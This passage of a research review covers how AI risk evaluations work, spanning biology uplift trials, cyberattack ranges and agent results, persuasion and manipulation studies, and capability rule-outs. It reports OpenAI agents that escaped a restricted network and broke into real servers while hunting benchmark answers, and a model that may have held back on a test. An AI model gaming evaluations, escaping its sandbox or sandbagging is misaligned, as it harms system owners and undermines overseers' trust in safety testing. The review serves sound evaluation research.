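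Trained people should also benefit from a better model sooner than novices, because they know what to ask and can more often recognise a wrong answer. If so, trials of novices will give a late warning, since people with partial training may be able to build a virus with a model's help some time before a complete beginner can.

The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, the biologists' chance of success would have to be 1,500 times higher. That is possible if a novice's chance of completing a whole weapon is close to zero, as the Boston results suggest it was in 2025. It would become impossible if models raised that chance even to a few per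 cent.

The calculation also assumes that training and intent are unrelated, but a group that wants a weapon can recruit trained people or send its members to university. Experts who can already make a dangerous virus gain little from AI. The largest increase in danger may come from people between novices and experts, such as someone with a first degree in biology who is good at using AI models. These people far outnumber experts and need much less help than novices.

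The Boston trial provides little evidence about people with more laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture. But no participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the trial compared complete beginners with people who had only slightly more experience.

Trained people have so far taken part mainly in desk trials, like the one in which AI improved biologists' plans for a catastrophic scenario. Testing them in a laboratory would be harder than testing novices because their experience varies more. Trained participants could include both a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of virology, and a small trial could easily end up with more of one kind in the AI arm. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each person's performance on one task with AI and a similar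 task without it, with half the participants using AI first. The two tasks would need to be equally difficult, and doing the first would have to give people little help with the second.

Righetti sees further problems with studying teams of experts who try to design something new, because the teams are hard to recruit, there is no established procedure to score their work against, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, since the study designs will take several attempts to get right. Active Site has suggested the smaller step of running its existing kind of trial with PhD students.

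## Cyberattack: a null trial and successful AI agents

A biological attack requires laboratory work, so a person has to act on a model's advice. A cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI *agent*, a model that can run programs and act on the results, can do much of the work itself. In May 2026 RAND published a randomised trial in which people gained little from using AI in simulated cyberattacks. Four weeks later RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved every challenge from the trial.

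### Tests that resemble the attack

The usual benchmark in this field is a set of *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), a format borrowed from security competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and anyone who breaks in can read the flag and submit it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a typical set-up using Cybench, a set of 39 challenges. The agent works on an isolated computer with a command line and a programming language. It has three chances to submit the flag, and software checks the answer.

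CTFs avoid several problems of biology question sets. They have no multiple-choice options that could give away the answer. The agent has to carry out its plan, so nobody has to judge whether the plan would work. The score also doesn't depend on how well a person understands and applies the model's advice.

An agent can still get a flag in a way the testers did not intend. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, searched for the solutions to a benchmark. They broke out of their restricted network and into servers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A benchmark score from such a run would mean little, but the break-in was better evidence of danger than a score because the agents had broken into real systems.

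Most CTFs test one or two skills, but a *cyber range* requires an attacker to complete a series of steps in a simulated network of many computers. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computation by a fixed factor, and they saw no levelling off. A low score on a range may therefore mean only that the tester used too little computation.

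### People with chatbots

AISI commissioned the RAND trial to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, some novices and others with technical experience, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack.

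AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose each skill group had 40 people per arm and AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% interval for the gain would run from about 3 points worse to 39 points better. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but that difference would be even less certain, with a standard error of about 15 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly call the evidence that novices gain more "limited".

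The harder chains had the same problem as the Boston laboratory trial, with too few successes in either arm to reveal a small benefit.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. A determined attacker already has the motivation, so only the basic skills would help them. Those skills could also bring in people who would otherwise have given up at the start.

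Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. These figures cover only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups with and without AI are comparable. For example, if AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the figures would understate how much time it saved everyone else.

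Refusals also reduced the help people received. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would use them.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study, did find a significant gain. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had code written by a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Like the step counts in the Boston trial, this gain is weaker evidence of danger than completed attacks would be.

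### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running a model as an agent on a user's computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour each, and that the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a program hung.

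| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models up to August 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Who did the work | Participants | The agent, with minimal supervision |
| Time on the harder challenges | Up to eight hours | Under an hour each |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |

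Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a warning that attackers could exploit partly repaired systems. It also makes the times and costs slightly less reliable, because at least one run started from an easier position than the participants did. This can't explain the overall result, since the first model to attack a system had no earlier work to build on.

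Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is a reasonable inference from how little the prompts contained, but no novices took part in the follow-up. A novice might misread the agent's report or stop when a program hangs.

### What changed between the two studies

The models were newer, they ran as agents, and people no longer did the work. These three changes came at once, but other evidence gives a rough idea of how much each mattered.

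AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Six months at that rate would multiply the length by about 2.4:

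2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

This is a large improvement, but AISI calls such measures inexact, because models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

The older models could probably have done much more as agents with the right tools than they did for RAND's participants. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes a test from the second half of 2025 in which two security companies, Irregular and Wiz, gave three models standard testing tools. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also available to RAND's participants. The challenges were different and all involved websites, so they may have been easier than RAND's.

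Even the choice of agent software affects a model's score. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% with one agent program and 59.3% with Claude Code. The difference between an agent and a chatbot could well be larger, since a chatbot user has to run each command, copy the result back and decide what to ask next.

People who supervise an agent may do much better than people who ask a chatbot for advice. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The gap was widest among lower-ranked teams. But the teams were not randomly assigned, and people who enter a contest with an AI agent may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant.

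This evidence suggests that using agents and removing the human bottleneck explain a good part of the change, and that better models explain the rest. Answering this directly would take two more experiments with RAND's challenges. Running GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 as an agent would show how much the newer models contributed. Giving one group of novices an agent and another a chatbot, both based on the same model, would show how much worse people do when they have to do the work themselves.

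### How long a null result lasts

Opus 4.6 came out about a month after RAND's last participants finished and more than three months before RAND published the trial. The null result was therefore already out of date as a guide to the danger when it was published, but it remains good evidence about what people could do with the chatbots of 2025.

The trial also measured the model as an assistant, whereas the follow-up measured it as a replacement for the attacker. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* defines "help" as how well an agent performs a task on its own, excluding any improvement in human performance. If an agent can complete an attack alone, a person's inability to follow its advice no longer limits the damage.

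A human uplift trial could still measure this danger. Uplift would be very large if nearly every novice succeeded with an agent and almost none succeeded without one. But the trial's result would then be nearly the same as that of an agent-only test, and getting it would take months of recruitment and scheduling. Human participants remain useful for testing the parts of a crime that the agent doesn't do and that RAND's challenges didn't cover, such as choosing a victim, getting hold of an unrestricted model, or avoiding arrest.

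Two real attacks fit the replacement picture. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that an inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies by leaving the work to two AI agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker left serious gaps in the operation, so the agents had not supplied all the caution of an experienced criminal. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, because the attackers had used an agent to coordinate the stages. The campaign used only about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated as medium risk. Neither case has a comparison group, so they can't show how many attacks would have happened without AI.

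An agent-only test can still understate the danger from skilled attackers, who may be able to steer the agent past its mistakes.

### Targets without defenders

The best reason to doubt these results is that nobody was defending the systems the agents attacked. RAND's challenges and AISI's early ranges were passive targets. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step company attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the range had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

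Detection matters more the longer an attack is. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps. The attacker gets through only about 19% of the time:

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

If the chance of detection at each step is 10%, the attacking agent succeeds about 3% of the time. The same agent would score 100% on a test without defenders.

A low success rate protects any one company better than it protects companies in general. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of AISI's results, reports that an attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about £65. That model completed only half of the steps on average, but if a stronger one cost the same and succeeded 19% of the time, an attacker who moved from company to company would pay about £340 per successful break-in. The undefended range is also fairly realistic for the many organisations that have nobody monitoring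 their networks.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the objection by running attacks on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. Alias Robotics, the company behind the research, says that attackers always succeeded without defenders, and that defenders reduced their success rate to between 0% and 55%. This wide range suggests that the quality of the defence matters a lot. Alias Robotics develops AI for cybersecurity, so it has an interest in showing that AI defenders work. A company with ordinary human staff might also respond more slowly than AI agents.

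AI can also help defenders before an attack begins. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, and found an unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Staff guided this search and could fix what it found, whereas CTFs and ranges measure only the attacker's side. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They expect such tests to be much more expensive and to depend on the defenders' skill.

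### Hardened networks in late 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier range, and its designers did not build in a route for an attacker to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

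| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the run counts and reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The result is unlikely to be luck, because twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate at 78% or higher with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

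These results partly resolve the objection about passive targets, because the agents got past software that automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity. But Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. AISI had also turned off one built-in protection that did not work well on simulated machines, and a configuration error let the models skip breaking in from outside. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The success rate against a well-staffed company is therefore still unknown, but almost certainly below 100%.

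Tests on real products support the range results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave agents security goals on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so an ordinary user would get less help. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models limit how long such protection lasts, because anyone can remove their safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model released in the autumn matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.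 In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

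## Persuasion: simulated listeners and real people

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack alone, but persuasion does harm by changing what a person believes or does. A test without human participants can only predict that change.

Tests with people are also much cheaper for persuasion than for biology. A participant needs only a web browser and about 15 minutes, and researchers can recruit thousands of people through websites that pay members to take part in studies. For one tournament in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,475 conversations in three weeks.

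Large samples give precise results. Suppose people's ratings of a policy on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a trial has 1,000 people per arm:

standard error = 20 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.9 points

The trial could then measure a 10-point shift to within about two points either way. These trials also avoid the shortage of successes that weakened the Boston laboratory trial, because almost everyone can give a rating.

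Automated tests still cost less per conversation. They also let developers study fraud without harming anyone, because an AI model plays the victim, whereas researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into a real fraud.

### The participant is the target

Participants play the attacker in a biology trial, where uplift is how much they improve, but they play the victim in a persuasion trial. The researchers take the attacker's role by giving the model its instructions, as a political campaign or con artist would outside the trial. They measure how far participants' opinions or actions shift compared with a control group that talked about something neutral.

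This shift is the model's persuasive effect. Uplift is how much more an attacker could achieve with the model than by other means, so it depends on who would otherwise do the persuading. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points, ordinary people by 4.7 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. On these figures, AI would produce 2.7 times the shift for a campaign that would otherwise rely on untrained volunteers, and about 1.6 times the shift for one that could hire champion debaters.

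A per-conversation ratio also leaves out volume. One operator can run thousands of AI conversations at once, so even a model no more persuasive than a volunteer would let a small group reach far more people.

Unlike a novice in a biology trial, a person being persuaded doesn't need to ask the model for anything, so the model's success depends much less on that person's skill.

### How far a conversation moves people

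Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and AISI, led three of the main sets of experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The leading models of the time moved agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

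The researchers also tested eight strategies for how the model argued. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Elicitation matters here as it does in biology. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer who tests only the unmodified model would underestimate what a determined campaign could do with it.

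The AI's advantage over the debaters in the 2026 experiments seems to have come mainly from how much information it could deliver. When the researchers limited the model to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

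### Substitutes for a human audience

Automated tests replace the human audience in several ways. Some use a simulated listener, another AI model that plays the target. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a listener who holds $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the listener to say a secret word without noticing. Other tests have an AI judge rate how persuasive a text is or decide whether an argument would change someone's mind. Still others count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, whether or not they work.

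These tests rank models in different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure one ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of this agreement came from the weaker models, which usually ranked near the bottom. For the five frontier models, which matter most to safety frameworks, the average correlation was zero.

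Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play MakeMeSay at all. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but when a test asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it argued for the false claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

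As with the biology question sets, a low manipulation score can therefore come from a very capable model that declines the task.

### Counting tactics and measuring results

Google DeepMind tested whether the number of manipulative tactics a model uses predicts its success with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

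Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. For half of this group, the model also had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

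An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or behaviour in the policy domain, and both did better than the cards on three of the four measures. With roughly 1,100 people per condition in each domain, the studies could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but more than tripling the share of replies that used these tactics did not produce a large gain.

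In the other domains, the instructions to manipulate sometimes led more people to strengthen an existing preference (in finance) or to switch sides (in health). The researchers did not count tactics there because they had checked the judge against human ratings only on policy. The evidence that manipulative tactics don't reliably predict success is therefore strongest for policy.

Among individual tactics, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups was associated with more. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

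Success in one domain also did not predict success in another. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. The comparison group may explain part of this difference, because the health cards, which looked like focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran the conversations with simulated participants, and the judge found manipulative tactics more often than with real ones. Simulated participants can therefore distort a count of tactics as well as a measure of success, probably because they respond differently from real people, which changes how the model replies.

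### Listeners who give in too easily or too rarely

Simulated listeners can greatly exaggerate a model's effect. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour on about 1,200 real people, a similar number of simulated copies based on their traits, and 1,200 invented characters. After a standard chat, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5 among the copies and 10 among the invented characters.

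The climate results give little reason to expect the exaggeration to be constant. If it were, testers could correct for it and still use simulations to compare strategies. Strategies that left simulated characters with higher scores for belief in climate change tended to leave real people with lower ones, although a correlation across four strategies could easily be chance. The researchers had also used 15,000 simulated conversations to help choose those strategies, and the results led them to drop one based on scientific information. In the much larger political experiments with real people, supplying information was the most persuasive strategy. Those experiments used different topics and models, but the simulations may have led the researchers to discard a good strategy before testing it on people.

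An artificial listener can also be too hard to persuade. In the game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target at first prefers C because it lacks some of the facts. It will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but it will choose B if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only those two facts.

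In one experiment the target was a bot programmed to follow its assigned preferences exactly. In a second, people played the same role, and in a third, people followed their own views. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded, depending on whether they could see the target's knowledge and preferences.

| Target | Knowledge and preferences | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
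| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own views | Visible | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's knowledge was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, which the researchers put at 10%. A developer who saw only this result might have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader. With real people, o3 scored higher than human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. The 94% figure comes from 18 games.

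To compare the bot with people on the same conversations, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen if given what o3 told people with their own views. The bot would have switched in 12% of the games, while the people switched in 66%. People often volunteered what they wanted, and o3 gave them a lot of information without asking much. The bot revealed nothing unless asked, and it kept its first choice whenever two options looked equally good.

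AI judges also predict individual reactions poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some judged too many replies persuasive and others too few. People responded better to new ideas, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

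Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since people might not predict a stranger's reaction much better. But the models agreed with each other far more than with the posters, so adding more AI judges would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Some automated tests do agree with human judgements. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had models converse as persuader and listener. They report that the results match human assessments from earlier studies. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, and both beat the weaker Claude 3 Haiku by 30%.

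This agreement may come from general ability more than from persuasiveness. Dementaviciute and colleagues included a version of this test among their nine, and its ranking correlated at 0.90 with a measure of general capability, more strongly than with any other persuasion test. Such a test can separate a weak model from a strong one, but it may misjudge models near the top. In the 2025 political experiments, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, although GPT-4.5 was probably a much larger model.

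### From a survey answer to lasting harm

A rating given minutes after a conversation is itself a proxy, because developers worry about events such as a swung election or widespread fraud, which a survey doesn't measure. Three results show how much an effect can shrink when researchers measure it later or study persuasion in ordinary use.

| Outcome | After one openly persuasive conversation | In a harder test |
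|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points, 5 to 10 months later |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | 21p | No detectable effect on a new donation about 4.5 months later |
| Imaginary vote on a basic income | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point, after eight weeks of covert persuasion |

The first two rows come from the 2026 contest between AI and human experts. AI's remaining effect on opinions was small, but the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The 2025 experiments fall in between, with about 40% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month. This decay matters more for an election campaign, whose effect has to last until people vote, than for a fraud, which has to work only until the victim sends the money.

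Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two studies totalling 14,779 people. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. For example, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

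The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. With so few combinations, the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. One plausible reason for a weak relationship is that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A survey of opinions would miss a model that gets existing supporters to act.

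The third row of the table comes from a test of covert persuasion in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

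Covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share reached 60% by the end.

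Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. If the covert version had no effect on people who never saw a mention, the average effect on the rest was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a whole discussion. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

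Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their result is good evidence about a company that quietly tries to steer the users of a general assistant. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that people come to for political argument, or a fraudster's bot that starts the conversation. Survey experiments match those cases more closely because the persuasive conversation does take place.

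### Opposite decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks. It said it would instead address the risk with measures such as rules on how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. A high score on a persuasion test therefore no longer triggers stronger safeguards under the framework.

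By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls exploratory. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company used the methods from its nine studies to test Gemini 3 Pro.

The later evidence gives some support to both companies. The small, fading effects found in realistic settings fit OpenAI's decision to treat persuasion differently from biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic. But when people have a persuasive conversation with a leading model, it shifts their views more than expert humans can, and a company that has dropped persuasion as a risk category has less reason to keep measuring this. Google DeepMind's approach costs relatively little because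 direct tests are affordable.

Its threshold is hard to apply, however, because it refers to severe harm, but the studies could ethically measure only mild outcomes, such as a preference for an invented supplement. King says the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held beliefs.

Regardless of OpenAI's decision, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

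## Ruling a capability in or out

After testing a model, a developer has to decide which side of a capability threshold it is on. To *rule out* a capability is to conclude that the model is below the threshold, and to *rule in* a capability is to conclude that the model has crossed it. Until recently developers mostly tried to rule capabilities out, with an argument like this:

1. The test is easier than the harmful task.
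2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model clearly failed the test.
4. So the model lacks the capability.

By the same reasoning, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. But being able to swim a length doesn't show that someone can swim the Channel, because most people who can swim a length can't.

*Safety Cases* (2024) adds two premises: that the testers have thought of the routes to harm that real users would find, and that the model won't gain the ability after release. If each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though it may still be.

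### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Its safety framework at the time required extra safeguards before releasing any model that would enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could not do this, because making such a weapon takes laboratory skills that models can't replace. It was still developing a laboratory test, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice create such a threat, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

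| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clearly failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 81% | about 79%, with a search engine | Probably | No |
| Gryphon test (unwritten laboratory knowledge) | 69% | not reported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cloning Scenarios (joining pieces of DNA) | 39% | 60%, with specialised software | No | Yes, but without the software |

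None of the tests met both conditions. Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview had crossed the threshold, and doubted that OpenAI could. Righetti could do the analysis only because OpenAI had published more detail than most other companies.

A test can rule out a capability only if it is easier than the harmful task, in the sense that anyone who can do the task could also pass the test. Cloning Scenarios doesn't meet this condition. It was designed to measure whether models could assist professional biologists, and experts took 10 to 60 minutes per question. Some viruses may need simpler cloning than that, and some weapons need none. Even ProtocolQA may not meet the condition. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that an attacker can look up the correct published protocol, and so may never need to spot a planted error. Developers may also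 prefer tasks that their model does badly on, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

Elicitation was also incomplete, and SecureBio warns that a rule-out is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. The model answered each cloning question in one attempt, whereas a novice could have worked through the problem with it step by step. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview tools that included DNA software and found "no clear effect" on this test, so missing software probably didn't cause the low score. Tools made a large difference on a cyberattack benchmark, however. Months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, a Google team used debugging tools to raise the model's scores from 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

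Testers can check their elicitation with a *positive control*, a model that they know has the capability. If their procedure doesn't bring out the capability in that model, a new model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. A positive control misleads testers if the new model recognises the test and holds back while the control does not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests this behaviour as one possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results in an uplift trial.

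A score shows a clear failure only if there is something to compare it with. OpenAI gave no expert score for the Gryphon test, and the answer keys of difficult tests often contain mistakes. In a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers, so Righetti thought 69% on the Gryphon test might already match an expert. The cloning result is clearer because, even with only 41 questions, the 95% interval of roughly 24% to 54% is below the experts' 60%.

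A model that clearly fails a test on its own may still help people do better on it. Righetti found a possible example in OpenAI's reports on a test with long written answers. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, but OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0%. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it did not, a developer who relied on GPT-4o's own score would have ruled out help that novices were already getting.

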